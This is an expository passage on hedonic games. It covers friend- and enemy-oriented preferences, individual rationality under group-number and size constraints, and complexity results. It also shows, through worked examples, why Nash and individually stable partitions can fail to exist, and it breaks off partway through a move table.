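# Stable Groups When People Accept and Reject Each Other: Why Stability Can Fail

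## Groups formed by acceptance and rejection

A hedonic game is a mathematical model of people who divide into groups and care only about who is in their own group. Economists and computer scientists use these games to study households, sports clubs, research teams, political parties and alliances between countries. They usually ask whether some division is stable, meaning roughly that no one has both a reason and an opportunity to break it up. When people can reject each other as well as seek each other out, a stable division may not exist. Whether one exists depends on who rejects whom and how much a rejection counts.

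Three people are enough to set up the problem. Person 1 accepts 2 and rejects 3. Person 2 accepts 3 and rejects 1. Person 3 accepts 1 and rejects 2. Each person therefore accepts someone who rejects them. There are five ways to divide them: all three together, everyone alone, or one of the three pairs with the remaining person alone. But the acceptances and rejections don't yet determine which of these divisions each person prefers. For example, person 1 might put up with 3 to be with 2, or might rather be alone.

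### The model

A hedonic game consists of a finite set of people and each person's ranking of all the groups that contain them. A group may be a single person. The ranking can have ties, but it must be complete (the person can compare any two groups) and transitive (someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C). Transitivity rules out cycles within one person's preferences, so any cycle in a hedonic game involves the preferences of more than one person.

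A partition divides all the people into groups that do not overlap. Each person judges a partition only by their own group. For example, if 1 and 2 are together, neither minds whether 3 and 4 are together or apart.

The word "hedonic" goes back to Greenberg and Dreze (1980), in *Hedonic Coalitions*. In their model, a person's utility depended not only on the coalition (the field's word for a group) they belonged to but also on the goods they consumed. Greenberg and Dreze found that coalitions may have to transfer goods to one another to reach a Pareto optimal outcome, where no one can gain unless someone else loses.

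The present form, without the goods, comes from three papers published two decades later. Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi (2001), in *Core in a simple coalition formation game*, let each person's payoff depend only on the members of that person's coalition. Romero-Medina and Cechlárová (2001) derived rankings of groups from rankings of persons. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, analysed several notions of stability for these games. With goods in the model, a person whom the others reject might bring enough of them to make up for being unwelcome. In a hedonic game as now defined, a rejected person cannot gain acceptance this way.

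"Stable" has several meanings in this field. A partition is individually rational if no one would rather be alone. It is Nash stable if no one would rather move to another existing group or be alone. It is individually stable if anyone who would like to join another group would make some member of that group worse off. It is core stable if no set of people would all be better off as a group of their own. Envy-freeness, a different sort of test, requires that no one would rather take another person's place.

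### What a rejection means

Rankings of groups are long because, in a game with n people, each person could belong to 2^(n−1) groups. That is four when n is 3, 512 when n is 10, and more than half a million when n is 20. So researchers usually ask for much less in their models, such as a list of whom each person accepts and rejects, and use a rule to turn it into a ranking of groups.

Dimitrov, Borm and colleagues proposed the two best-known rules in *Simple Priorities and Core Stability in Hedonic Games* (2006). In their model, each person sorts everyone else into friends and enemies. A person with enemy-oriented preferences prefers groups with fewer enemies and, if the number of enemies is equal, groups with more friends. A person with friend-oriented preferences looks first for more friends, then for fewer enemies.

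Suppose person 1 has 2 as a friend and 3 as an enemy. The groups that contain person 1 are {1}, {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3}. The enemy-oriented rule puts the two groups without 3 first, and ranks {1,2} above {1} because 2 is a friend. It ranks {1,2,3} above {1,3} for the same reason. The full order, from best to worst, is {1,2}, {1}, {1,2,3}, {1,3}. The friend-oriented rule puts the two groups with 2 first, and the order is {1,2}, {1,2,3}, {1}, {1,3}.

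The two orders have the same best and worst groups. They differ only in whether person 1 prefers being alone or being with both of the others. By symmetry, the same is true for 2 and 3. So with the same acceptances and rejections, all three people prefer being alone to being in the group of three under the enemy-oriented rule, and have the opposite preference under the friend-oriented rule.

A hedonic game is additively separable if each person gives every other person a number and values a group by adding up the numbers of its other members (being alone is worth 0). Both rules can be written this way. For a game with n people, Woeginger (2012), in *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation*, sets a friend at 1 and an enemy at −n for enemy-oriented preferences, and a friend at n and an enemy at −1 for friend-oriented ones. An enemy at −n outweighs all the friends a person could have,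 because there are only n−1 other people. For our three people, the group of all three is worth 1 − 3 = −2 to each of them under the enemy-oriented rule and 3 − 1 = 2 under the friend-oriented rule.

Only the ratio between the two numbers matters. Elkind, Flammini and Varricchio (2025), in *Maximizing the Egalitarian Welfare in Friends and Enemies Games*, use 1 and −1/n for friend-oriented preferences and get the same rankings. Suppose a friend is worth 1 and an enemy −c. Then the group of all three is worth 1 − c to each person, who prefers it to being alone if c is below 1 and prefers being alone if c is above 1. Larger games allow attitudes in between. At c = 1.5, for example, two friends make up for one enemy but one friend doesn't, so the person is neither friend-oriented nor enemy-oriented. Additive numbers can also express how much one person likes another, which a count of friends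 can't.

Dimitrov and colleagues had no place for indifference, because in their model anyone who is not a friend is an enemy. That is a strong assumption in many of the situations one would like to model. Schierreich and Schlotter (2026), in *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games*, describe a summer camp whose organiser has to assign children to cabins. Some of the children are close friends, a few pairs dislike each other, and most are indifferent to the rest. Suppose the camp has twenty children and each has two friends. Without a third category, every child has seventeen enemies, and an enemy-oriented child would rather sleep alone than share a cabin with any of the seventeen. Ota, Barrot and colleagues, in *Core Stability in Hedonic Games among Friends and Enemies*, therefore added neutrals, people to whom someone is indifferent. A neutral is worth 0 and enters neither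 count. (Their addition turns out not to be harmless for stability, even though it looks like a simplification.)

People's views of each other can also be turned into rankings of groups without counting friends and enemies. In *Stability in One-Sided Matching Markets*, Cechlárová and Romero-Medina (1998) have each person rank the others, leaving out anyone unacceptable. An optimist then judges a group by its best member, and prefers the smaller group if the best members are equally good. A pessimist judges a group by its worst member, so one unacceptable person makes a group worse than being alone. In our example, where each list contains one name, the optimist's ranking is the same as the friend-oriented one, and the pessimist's is the same as the enemy-oriented one except for a tie at the bottom. The rankings are less alike when lists are longer, because an optimist whose favourite is already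 in the group would rather not add a second friend, who only makes the group larger.

In *Boolean Hedonic Games*, Aziz, Harrenstein and colleagues (2015) have people judge groups instead of each other. Each person sorts groups into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and has no preferences within either class. A person can state the satisfactory groups as a logical formula, such as "with 2 or 3, but not with 4". In one of their examples, person 1 wants a group of at least three and person 2 wants a group of exactly three. Person 3 wants to be with 1 or 2 but not with 4, and person 4 objects only to being with 2 and 3 at once. Exactly one partition satisfies everyone: {1,2,3} and {4}.

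This format can express demands that a count of friends cannot, but it has trouble representing the preferences of our three people. Suppose person 1's formula is "with 2 and not with 3". Then only {1,2} is satisfactory, and 1 is indifferent between being alone and being with 3. If the formula is just "not with 3", then {1} and {1,2} are equally good, so 1 no longer prefers being with 2 to being alone. Person 1 needs three levels of preference to rank being with 2 above being alone and being alone above being with 3, but a formula allows only two, satisfied or not satisfied.

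Here are person 1's rankings under all these rules:

| Rule | Person 1's ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Enemy-oriented | {1,2}, {1}, {1,2,3}, {1,3} |
| Friend-oriented | {1,2}, {1,2,3}, {1}, {1,3} |
| Best member | {1,2}, {1,2,3}, {1}, {1,3} |
| Worst member | {1,2}, {1}, then {1,2,3} and {1,3} tied |
| Yes or no: "with 2 and not with 3" | {1,2}, then the other three tied |
| Yes or no: "not with 3" | {1,2} and {1} tied, then {1,2,3} and {1,3} tied |

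### One-way and mutual rejection

All the rejections among our three people are one-way, meaning that in every pair, one person accepts the other and is rejected in return. The model doesn't require this. Relations are symmetric if people always return each other's friendship and enmity, and many games fall in between. Chen, Csáji and colleagues (2023), in *Hedonic Games With Friends, Enemies, and Neutrals*, give the example of authors, among whom acceptance is mostly one-way because a prominent author has many followers and follows few of them back.

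Elkind and colleagues give a similar three-person example, in which person 1 has 2 as a friend, 2 has 3, and 3 has 2. As in our example, everyone has one friend and one enemy, and the group of all three is worth the same to each person as before. But 2 and 3 accept each other, so the pair {2,3} is the favourite group of both its members under either rule. No pair in our example is the favourite of both its members, so we can't tell whether such a pair exists just from how many friends and enemies each person has.

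Under the enemy-oriented rule, it often doesn't matter which of two people rejects the other. Woeginger points out that if x considers y an enemy, x would rather be alone than in any group with y, so y's friendly feelings towards x are of no use to y. One can therefore ignore every one-way friendship and keep only the mutual ones. That leaves no friendships among our three people, and only the one between 2 and 3 in the example from Elkind and colleagues.

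This shortcut relies on x being able to leave or refuse. If y can join x's group without permission, as Nash stability allows, the direction of the rejection matters again, because y has a reason to follow x and x has a reason to get away. Under the friend-oriented rule, one-way friendships count in full, so person 1 enjoys 2's company in the group of all three even if 2 does not consider 1 a friend.

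### Cycles of rejections and cycles of rankings

The three people in our example form a cycle of rejections: 1 rejects 3, who rejects 2, who rejects 1. A quite different cycle can arise among people who all accept each other. Woeginger gives a three-person game in which everyone likes both possible partners better than being alone but dislikes the group of three. With numbers for names, the rankings are as follows, best first:

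- Person 1: {1,2}, {1,3}, {1}, {1,2,3}
- Person 2: {2,3}, {1,2}, {2}, {1,2,3}
- Person 3: {1,3}, {2,3}, {3}, {1,2,3}

This is a cycle of rankings. As before, person 1 likes {1,2} best, person 2 likes {2,3} best and person 3 likes {1,3} best, but person 1 now ranks {1,3} above being alone instead of below it. As a result, both members of each of the three pairs prefer it to being alone, and one of them would rather be in a different pair. Among the enemy-oriented people in the cycle of rejections, by contrast, no pair has two members who both prefer it to being alone.

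These two are encoded differently, but they are easy to confuse because a drawing of each would show three people and three arrows going round. Counts of friends and enemies can't represent "I like both 2 and 3, but 2 more", so rules that use only those counts can't produce Woeginger's rankings. Additive numbers can represent that preference, but when three people all like each other, they give the wrong result for the group of three, because adding a person one likes always raises the sum and everyone would want to be in one big group.

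Additive numbers can produce a cycle of rankings only if something keeps the groups small, and rejections can do that. In another of Woeginger's examples, five people sit at a round table, and each gives 2 to the neighbour on the left, 1 to the neighbour on the right, and −4 to each of the two people across the table. Any group of three or more then contains someone who would rather be alone. The rejections are all mutual, and they limit people to pairs of neighbours. Everyone accepts both neighbours but prefers the left one, which creates the cycle.

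### Groups of two

The stable roommates problem explicitly limits groups to pairs. The task is to pair up people who rank each other so that no two of them would both prefer being together to what they have. This is a hedonic game in which everyone ranks every group of three or more below being alone. Woeginger's three-person game is a roommates problem.

Cechlárová and Romero-Medina arrive at nearly the same problem without banning larger groups. Suppose people are pessimists, who judge a group by the member they like least, and rank one another without ties. In any group of three or more, a person and their favourite member could leave and form a pair. That person would be strictly better off, and the favourite would be no worse off.

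A roommates problem needs only each person's list of acceptable partners in order of preference. Cechlárová and Romero-Medina begin by deleting a name from a list whenever the person named does not accept the list's owner, because such a pair can never last. In one of their examples, person 1 accepts 2 and 4 and likes them equally, but 2 accepts only 3, and 4 accepts only 5. Person 3 ranks 1 first and 2 second, and person 5 ranks 1 first and 4 second. Since 1 does not accept 3 or 5, and neither 2 nor 4 accepts 1, the deletions empty person 1's list and remove 1 from everyone else's. The others form the pairs {2,3} and {4,5}, and person 1 stays alone despite being the first choice of both 3 and 5.

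If we do the same to the cycle of rejections, all three lists become empty. Person 1 loses 2, who does not accept 1, and the other two lose their entries in the same way. In the cycle of rankings, the lists are "2, 3" for person 1, "3, 1" for person 2 and "1, 2" for person 3. There is nothing to delete because every acceptance is mutual. The results of Irving and Tan on when a stable pairing exists start from lists of this kind.

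## Individual rationality and the number of groups

A partition is individually rational if no one would rather be alone than in their group. This is a minimum requirement for stability, because a person who would rather be alone can leave without anyone's consent. If there can be any number of groups of any size, it is easy to satisfy in every hedonic game by putting each person in a group of their own.

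Individual rationality can only be a problem if something keeps people from being alone. A maximum group size doesn't prevent this, because a group of one is within any limit. But if the number of groups is fixed or groups have a minimum size, there may be no individually rational partition. For example, the organiser of a summer camp has fewer cabins than children, and may not want to open a cabin for a single child.

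### Limits on number and size

Sometimes the size limits alone rule out every partition, whatever people think of each other. Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*, point out that eight people can't form groups of between five and seven, because eight is too many for one group and too few for two. If every group must have between λ and μ members, n people can form such groups exactly when n ≤ ⌊n/λ⌋ · μ, where ⌊n/λ⌋ is n/λ rounded down. With limits of five and seven, nine people can't form such groups either, but any number from ten upwards can.

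The meaning of "would rather be alone" is less obvious when the rules don't allow anyone to be alone. Fioravantes, Gahlawat and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games: Additively Separable and Fractional Preferences*, interpret it as a wish to leave the game altogether. They also suggest treating it as a thought experiment, in which a partition is undesirable if someone would leave, even if nobody can.

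Bullinger and colleagues count only moves into groups of a permitted size, so a partition can be Nash stable without being individually rational if the minimum size is two or more. For example, if two people reject each other but have to form a pair, neither can move to another permitted group. The pair is therefore Nash stable, although both would rather be alone.

### Who can share a group

For people who sort each other into friends, enemies and neutrals, Schierreich and Schlotter give a simple test of individual rationality under each of the two standard rules:

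- Under enemy-oriented preferences, a partition is individually rational if and only if no group contains anyone's enemy.
- Under friend-oriented preferences, it is individually rational if and only if each person has a friend in their group or no enemy in it.

Individual rationality compares a group with being alone, where a person has neither friends nor enemies around. Under the enemy-oriented rule, a group with even one enemy is worse than being alone, and a group without enemies is at least as good. Under the friend-oriented rule, a group with at least one friend is better than being alone, and enemies affect the comparison only if there is no friend.

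Neither test requires counting friends or enemies. Under the friend-oriented rule, one friend outweighs ten enemies, and a second friend makes no difference to individual rationality.

### Rejection as graph colouring

Under enemy-oriented preferences, the problem becomes graph colouring, a much older problem. Each person is a point, and a line joins two people if either of them rejects the other. A colouring gives each point a colour so that no line has the same colour at both ends. If each colour stands for a group, the colourings are exactly the individually rational partitions, as Schierreich and Schlotter observe.

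The lines need no arrows, because under this rule a one-way rejection keeps two people apart just as a mutual one does. Friendships don't appear in the drawing, because no friend can make up for an enemy.

Suppose five people sit in a circle and each rejects both neighbours. They can't form two groups without putting neighbours together. If person 1 is in group A, then 2 has to be in B, 3 in A, 4 in B and 5 in A, but 5 and 1 are neighbours. Starting with 1 in B only swaps the letters. Three groups are enough, for example {1,3}, {2,4} and {5}.

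The same argument applies to a circle of any size. With two groups, each step round the circle has to change the group, and the last step has to return to the starting group, so the number of steps must be even. Six people can form {1,3,5} and {2,4,6}, but two groups are not enough for seven people, just as they are not enough for five. If the drawing contains no circle with an odd number of people, two groups are always enough. The three people in the cycle of rejections form the smallest odd circle. Their rejections are all one-way, but each pair still has a line between them, so they need three groups under the enemy-oriented rule.

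People can form more groups than necessary, up to one group per person. If nobody in a group rejects anyone else in it, the same is true after the group splits. The circle of five can therefore form four groups, {1,3}, {2}, {4} and {5}, or five groups of one.

This is no longer true if the groups must also be as equal in size as possible. Suppose there are two camps of three people, and everyone rejects all the members of the other camp but nobody in their own. Two groups work, because each camp can be a group. Three groups would have to be pairs, each from within one camp, but a camp of three can't split into pairs. Four groups work, because each camp can split into a pair and a single person.

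Two people are in conflict if there is a line between them. If nobody is in conflict with more than d others, d + 1 groups are always enough to keep people who are in conflict apart. If we place people one at a time, each newcomer is in conflict with at most d people, so at least one group contains none of them. András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1970 that d + 1 groups are enough even when group sizes must differ by at most one, which is much harder to show. For example, if no child at a camp is in conflict with more than four others, the children can be split among five cabins whose numbers of children differ by at most one.

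### Two groups and three

An organiser with fewer groups than that has to find out whether an individually rational partition exists. This is easy with two groups and enemy-oriented preferences. The organiser puts someone in group A, everyone in conflict with them in B, everyone in conflict with those people in A, and so on. If this forces two people in conflict into the same group, as in the circle of five, no such partition exists. Otherwise, everyone connected to the first person through conflicts has a place, and the only choice left is whether to swap A and B for all of them.

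Schierreich and Schlotter extend this to groups with limits on their sizes. Their algorithm takes the connected sets one at a time and keeps a list of the sizes that group A could have so far. For example, suppose 1 is in conflict with 2, 3 and 4, and 5 is in conflict with 6. Group A gets either 1 or all of 2, 3 and 4, plus one of 5 and 6. It can have two or four members but not three, so these six people can form two groups but not two groups of three. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of people.

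With three groups, placing one person in A no longer determines where everyone in conflict with them must go, because each could go in B or C. Schierreich and Schlotter show that the problem is then NP-complete, even if everyone has exactly four enemies. A problem is NP-complete if one can check a proposed solution quickly, and if a quick way of deciding whether a solution exists would also give a quick way of deciding every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe that no such quick way exists.

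A theorem that R. Leonard Brooks proved in 1941 implies that, if nobody is in conflict with more than three others, three groups are enough unless some four people are all in conflict with each other. It is therefore sufficient to look for such a foursome. When people have four conflicts each, there may be no small set of people that explains why three groups are not enough. Václav Chvátal described a graph in 1970 that can be read as twelve people, each in conflict with four others. No three of them are all in conflict with each other, yet they cannot be split into three groups without conflict.

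If the organiser also fixes the sizes of the three groups, the problem can be hard even when people have fewer enemies. It is NP-complete when each person has exactly three enemies and the groups must contain 40%, 30% and 30% of the people.

### When a friend makes up for an enemy

This example has the same three people as the cycle of rejections, where 1 accepts 2, 2 accepts 3 and 3 accepts 1, but they now have friend-oriented preferences.

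Putting all three people in one group is individually rational, because everyone's friend is in it. Three groups are also individually rational, as is always the case when everyone is alone. A partition into two groups must consist of a pair and a single person. In {1,2}, person 2 is with an enemy and without a friend, and would rather be alone. The same is true of person 3 in {2,3} and person 1 in {1,3}. So no partition into two groups is individually rational, although the partitions into one and three groups are.

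Larger circles have a wider gap between the possible numbers of groups. Suppose twenty people with friend-oriented preferences stand in a circle, and each has the next person as their only friend and everyone else as an enemy. Anyone who is not alone needs the next person in the circle to be in their group, that person needs the one after them, and so on around the circle. These people can therefore form one group or twenty, but no number in between. Splitting a group never makes anyone prefer to be alone under enemy-oriented preferences, but under friend-oriented preferences it can, because someone may lose their only friend and be left with enemies.

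Deciding whether a partition exists is also harder. Schierreich and Schlotter prove that the friend-oriented problem is NP-complete with just two groups, even if all relations are mutual and only two people have no friends. Their proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether people can be divided into two sides so that every trio on a given list has members on both sides.

They turn this puzzle into a hedonic game by adding people. Two guards have no friends and reject each other, so they must be in different groups. Each trio also gets two delegates. One is a mutual enemy of the first guard, and the other is a mutual enemy of the second. Because the guards have no friends, each delegate must be in the group of the guard who is not their enemy, which puts the two delegates in different groups. Each delegate also has an enemy among the other trios' delegates in the same group,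 and their only friends are the three members of their own trio. Both delegates therefore need at least one member of the trio with them, which splits the trio. The original people have no enemies and can go in any group, so the game has an individually rational partition exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The enemy-oriented problem with two groups is easy because each placement determines the next. A delegate needs any one of three friends, and these choices make the problem with delegates hard.

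Groups of at most two members are an exception. The two rules agree on which of these groups are acceptable, because a person paired with an enemy has no room for a friend. A pair is acceptable if neither person rejects the other, so Schierreich and Schlotter can use a standard algorithm to find as many such pairs as possible. With groups of three, the friend-oriented problem is NP-complete again.

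### When people give each other numbers

Suppose people give each other arbitrary numbers, and each person adds up the numbers they gave to the others in their group. Individual rationality requires that nobody's sum is negative. Fioravantes and colleagues note that taking an average instead makes no difference, because dividing by the size of the group doesn't change the sign. Even with only two groups, the arithmetic can make this requirement impossible to meet. The following example uses the construction from Fioravantes and colleagues' proof that the problem is NP-complete for any fixed number of groups of at least two.

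Suppose A and B give each other −5, as do C and D. A and B each give −15 to both C and D, and vice versa. Four other people like A, B, C and D and are indifferent to each other, so they are happy anywhere. A, B, C and D each give these four people the values 3, 3, 3 and 1.

Suppose we want two groups. Neither A nor B can be with C or D, because the four likeable people are worth only 10 in total, which doesn't make up for −15. So A and B are in one group, and C and D are in the other. Each pair needs likeable people worth at least 5 to accept being together, and since the total is 10, each must get exactly 5. But no selection from 3, 3, 3 and 1 adds up to 5, so there is no individually rational partition into two groups. If the values were 4, 3, 2 and 1, there would be such a partition, with 4 and 1 in one group and 3 and 2 in the other.

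Some patterns avoid the problem whatever the numbers are. We draw a line between two people if at least one of them likes or dislikes the other. If the drawing has no cycles, we can split the people into two groups with no lines inside either group. This separates all friends, but nobody would rather be alone, because everyone is only with people to whom they are indifferent. Splitting the groups further gives any larger number of groups.

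### Mutual and one-way relations

Under friend-oriented preferences, unlike enemy-oriented ones, it can matter a great deal whether relations are mutual. Schierreich and Schlotter call someone with enemies but no friends a "recluse". If all relations are mutual and there are no recluses, an individually rational partition exists for every number of groups from one to the number of people.

To see why, suppose four people are in a row, and each is friends with their neighbours and rejects everyone else. All four can be together. Moving person 4 into a separate group gives two groups, {1,2,3} and {4}. Moving person 3 out as well gives three, {1,2}, {3} and {4}. Everyone left in the original group still has a friend there, until only one person remains. The general proof does the same with any connected network of friends, always removing someone at the end of a branch. If there are several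 separate networks, the organiser can form fewer groups by merging whole networks, since everyone keeps their friends.

A one-way circle of friendships has no end to start from, and anyone who leaves it is somebody's only friend. Schierreich and Schlotter use this to prove that the problem is NP-complete without recluses if relations can be one-way. They start with a three-colour colouring problem and attach a long one-way circle of new people to each point. They then require so many groups that every new person has to be alone. The original people, who have no friends among themselves, must fit into three groups, which is the colouring problem.

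One-way relations can make individual rationality impossible even if only one person is unpopular. Suppose ten people must form two groups of five. Nine of them reject the tenth, and there are no other rejections. The nine are in three circles of three, where each person's only friend is the next one in the circle. Four of the nine must join the tenth person, and each of the four needs their friend to come too. Whole circles must therefore join together, so the number who join must be a multiple of three and cannot be four. If the friendships within each circle were mutual, two people from one circle and two from another could join.

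If only one person is rejected by anyone and groups can differ in size, we can leave that person alone and put the others together. Requiring equal sizes makes the problem NP-complete in general, even with only one rejected person. However, Schierreich and Schlotter have a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where all relations are mutual and one person is involved in every rejection.

They find a similar contrast when each person has at most one enemy. If enmity is mutual, one can line people up with enemies next to each other and assign them in turn to two or more groups. This separates all enemies and keeps group sizes within one of each other. If enmity is one-way, many people may have the same enemy, and the problem is NP-complete even for two groups of any size.

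Several cases with mutual relations remain unresolved. The table shows what is known about friend-oriented preferences, depending on how many enemies each person may have:

| Most enemies per person | Number of groups fixed | Sizes also as equal as possible | Size of each group fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial | polynomial | open |
| 2 | open | open | open |
| 3 | open | open | NP-complete |
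| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

When each person has at most two enemies, the first two cases are open only for two groups. With three or more groups, a suitable partition always exists because all enemies can be kept apart, and the Hajnal–Szemerédi theorem shows that this is possible even when the groups must be equal in size. When only the number of groups is fixed, a suitable partition always exists if there are no recluses, and the problem is NP-complete if there are two. The complexity with exactly one recluse is also unknown.

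## Stability against moves by one person

In an individually rational partition, nobody would rather be alone, but someone may still prefer another group to their own. Suppose people can move one at a time, either to another existing group or to being alone, while everyone else stays where they are. People move only if it makes them strictly better off, and they don't consider what others might do next. Groups can be any size unless stated otherwise.

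There are four standard notions of stability against such moves, which differ in who can veto a move:

- Nash stability: nobody can, so a partition is stable only if no one wants to move.
- Individual stability: any member of the group the person wants to join.
- Contractual Nash stability: any member of the group the person wants to leave.
- Contractual individual stability: any member of either group.

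People veto a move only if it makes them worse off, so someone who is indifferent does not object. A person who leaves to be alone has no receiving group to ask, and a person who was alone leaves nobody behind who could object.

More vetoes mean fewer possible moves. A Nash stable partition is therefore stable in all four senses, and a partition that is individually stable or contractually Nash stable is also contractually individually stable.

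Bogomolnaia and Jackson studied three of these notions. Sung and Dimitrov added contractual Nash stability in *A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games* (2005). Their example is a society of criminal gangs, where joining a gang may be easier than getting its permission to leave. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe mention more familiar vetoes, those over entry, in *Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2023). Their examples are the EU and NATO, whose members must all agree before a new country can join.

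### The pursuer and the pursued

Two people are enough to make Nash stability impossible. This happens when person 1 wants to be with person 2, but person 2 would rather be alone. If they are together, 2 leaves, and if they are apart, 1 joins 2. These are the only possible partitions, so neither is Nash stable.

The cycle of 1 joining 2 and 2 leaving ends if either the group being joined or the group being left can veto a move. If 2 can refuse to let 1 in, they stay apart, which is individually stable. If 1 can refuse to let 2 leave, they stay together, which is contractually Nash stable even though 2 would rather be alone. A contractually Nash stable partition therefore need not be individually rational. An individually stable partition always is, because only the group being joined has a veto, and a person who leaves to be alone has no group to join.

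When everyone has friend-oriented preferences and there are no neutrals, a single pair of people can rule out a Nash stable partition, however many other people there are. This happens when one of them has no friends and is the other's only friend. The first leaves any group to be alone, and the second then follows. Chen and colleagues give a four-person example in which the partition {1,2}, {3}, {4} fails because 3 wants to join 4, and every other partition fails too.

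These failures also occur outside contrived examples. Bullinger and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Bullinger and Kraiczy on games in which people give each other random numbers. With high probability, such a game has no Nash stable partition, although individually stable and contractually Nash stable partitions exist and are easy to find.

### The one-way circle of three

In the cycle of rejections, 1 accepts 2, 2 accepts 3 and 3 accepts 1, and each of them rejects the person who accepts them. Under enemy-oriented preferences, none of the five partitions is Nash stable:

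- If everyone is alone, 1 wants to join 2 (and 2 wants to join 3, and 3 wants to join 1).
- In {1,2}, {3}, person 2 is with an enemy and wants to leave.
- In {2,3}, {1}, the same is true of 3.
- In {1,3}, {2}, the same is true of 1.
- If all three are together, each of them would rather be alone.

The moves can go on forever. For example, person 1 joins person 2, person 2 leaves to join person 3, person 3 leaves to join person 1, and person 1 leaves to join person 2 again.

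If people can refuse entry, the partition in which everyone is alone is individually stable, because person 2 refuses person 1, 3 refuses 2 and 1 refuses 3. It is the only individually stable partition, since in each of the other four someone would rather be alone.

Those other four are exactly the contractually Nash stable partitions. In {1,2}, {3}, person 1 is in their favourite group and would object to 2 leaving, and 3 would rather be alone than join them. In the group of three, everyone wants to leave, but each person has someone who likes them and would object. The partition in which everyone is alone is not contractually Nash stable, because 1 can join 2 without leaving anyone behind.

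Under friend-oriented preferences, each person prefers the group of three to being alone. Anyone who leaves that group can only be alone, so the group is Nash stable. Everyone being alone is still not Nash stable. Neither is a pair plus one person alone, which isn't even individually rational.

| Partition | Enemy-oriented preferences | Friend-oriented preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | individually stable | individually stable |
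| A pair and a single person | contractually Nash stable | only contractually individually stable |
| All three together | contractually Nash stable | Nash stable |

The entry for pairs changes because the person who is alone now wants to join the pair, and doing so leaves nobody behind. If a friend is worth 1 and an enemy is worth −c, this game has a Nash stable partition exactly when c is at most 1.

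### When the moves must end

Bogomolnaia and Jackson showed that a Nash stable partition always exists in additively separable games in which any two people give each other the same number.

The proof, which Bullinger and colleagues write out, looks at the total of what everyone's group is worth to them. Suppose person x moves from group A to group B. Then x loses the values of the people in A and gains the values of the people in B, and comes out ahead. Since the numbers are mutual, each person in A loses exactly what x loses by leaving them, and each person in B gains exactly what x gains by joining them. Together, the others therefore gain as much as x does:

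change in the total = 2 × (x's gain)

The total rises with every move, so no partition can occur twice. There are only finitely many partitions, so the moves must end, and they can end only in a partition where nobody wants to move. A partition with the highest possible total is Nash stable because any move would have to raise the total, which is impossible.

Suppose persons 1 and 2 give each other a value of 3, persons 2 and 3 give each other 2, and persons 1 and 3 give each other −4. They start out alone, with a total of 0. Person 3 joins person 2, and the total rises to 4. Person 2 then leaves person 3 for person 1. Person 2 gains 1, person 1 gains 3 and person 3 loses 2, so the total rises to 6. Person 3 is now alone but doesn't want to join the others, because that would give person 3 a value of 2 − 4 = −2. Nobody else wants to move either.

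One-way rejection violates the premise that the two numbers are equal. Suppose the pursuer values the pursued at 1, and the pursued values the pursuer at −1. When the pursuer joins, the pursuer's gain cancels the pursued's loss. When the pursued leaves, the pursued's gain cancels the pursuer's loss. The total stays at 0, so it doesn't limit the number of moves.

When people only sort each other into friends, enemies and neutrals, the proof works if relations are mutual, because all friends count the same and so do all enemies. If preferences are also friend-oriented, a Nash stable partition puts each connected network of friends in its own group and leaves anyone without friends alone. Anyone who moved to another group would lose all their friends and gain none.

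When people like some friends more than others, mutual friendship is no longer enough to guarantee stability. Sung and Dimitrov show this with the round table of five, where the left neighbour is worth 2, the right neighbour 1 and anyone else −4. Suppose 5 is on the left of 1, 1 is on the left of 2, and so on, and the people start as {1,2}, {3,4}, {5}. Person 1 leaves 2 for 5. This leaves 2 alone, so 3 leaves 4 for 2. Then 5 leaves 1 for 4, 2 leaves 3 for 1, and 4 leaves 5 for 3, which brings back the original partition. In each move, the mover gains 1, the person who was alone gains 1 and the abandoned partner loses 2, so the total value stays at 6.

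Brandt and colleagues point out that even with equal numbers, the number of moves before the process ends can grow exponentially with the number of people.

### When a right to refuse entry is not enough

Every move at the round table has the consent of the receiving group, because the person who is alone is glad to have either neighbour. No partition is individually stable. People can only be in pairs of neighbours or alone, and since five is odd, someone is alone. If two neighbours are alone, they form a pair. If only one person is alone, the neighbour who likes that person best leaves their partner to join the person who is alone.

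The three-person cycle of rankings fails in the same way. If 1 and 2 are together, 2 leaves to join 3, then 3 leaves to join 1, and then 1 leaves to join 2. A cycle of rejections also rules out Nash stability, but people can still refuse each other and stay alone. In a cycle of rankings, a right to refuse doesn't help, because everyone is willing to accept the person who wants to join them.

This kind of cycle needs at least two degrees of liking. Bullinger and colleagues note that individually stable and contractually Nash stable partitions always exist if everyone gives each friend the same positive number and each enemy the same negative number, and nobody is neutral toward anyone. Enemy-oriented and friend-oriented preferences both meet these conditions.

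When people can also be neutral toward each other, an individually stable partition is no longer guaranteed, even though neutrals are worth 0. *Unknown Agents in Friends Oriented Hedonic Games* (Barrot, Ota and colleagues, 2019) contains a game with twelve people and friend-oriented preferences in which no partition is individually stable. We can picture the twelve as three households of three people each, X, Y and Z, and three guests.

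As in the circle above, guest 1 likes guest 2, 2 likes 3 and 3 likes 1. But here each guest is indifferent to the person who likes them, instead of rejecting that person.

Each household has three members, who stay together and will not live with an enemy. One member has no friends, so leaves any group that contains an enemy. The other two have that member as their only friend, so they follow. The households reject each other. Each household is indifferent to two of the guests and rejects the third: X rejects guest 3, Y rejects guest 1 and Z rejects guest 2.

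Two households will take each guest. The guest has two friends in each, but one household also contains an enemy. This is household X for guest 1, Y for guest 2 and Z for guest 3. Guests prefer the household without the enemy unless the guest they like is in the other one, since that guest is a third friend there and outweighs the enemy.

Suppose guests 1 and 2 are with X and guest 3 is with Z. The moves then go as follows:

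| Move | With X | With Y | With Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1, 2 | none | 3 |
| 3 goes to Y to avoid an enemy | 1, 2 | 3 | none |
| 2 follows 3 | 1 | 2, 3 | none |
| 1 goes to Z to avoid an enemy | none | 2, 3 | 1 |
| 3 follows 1 | none | 2 | 1, 3 |
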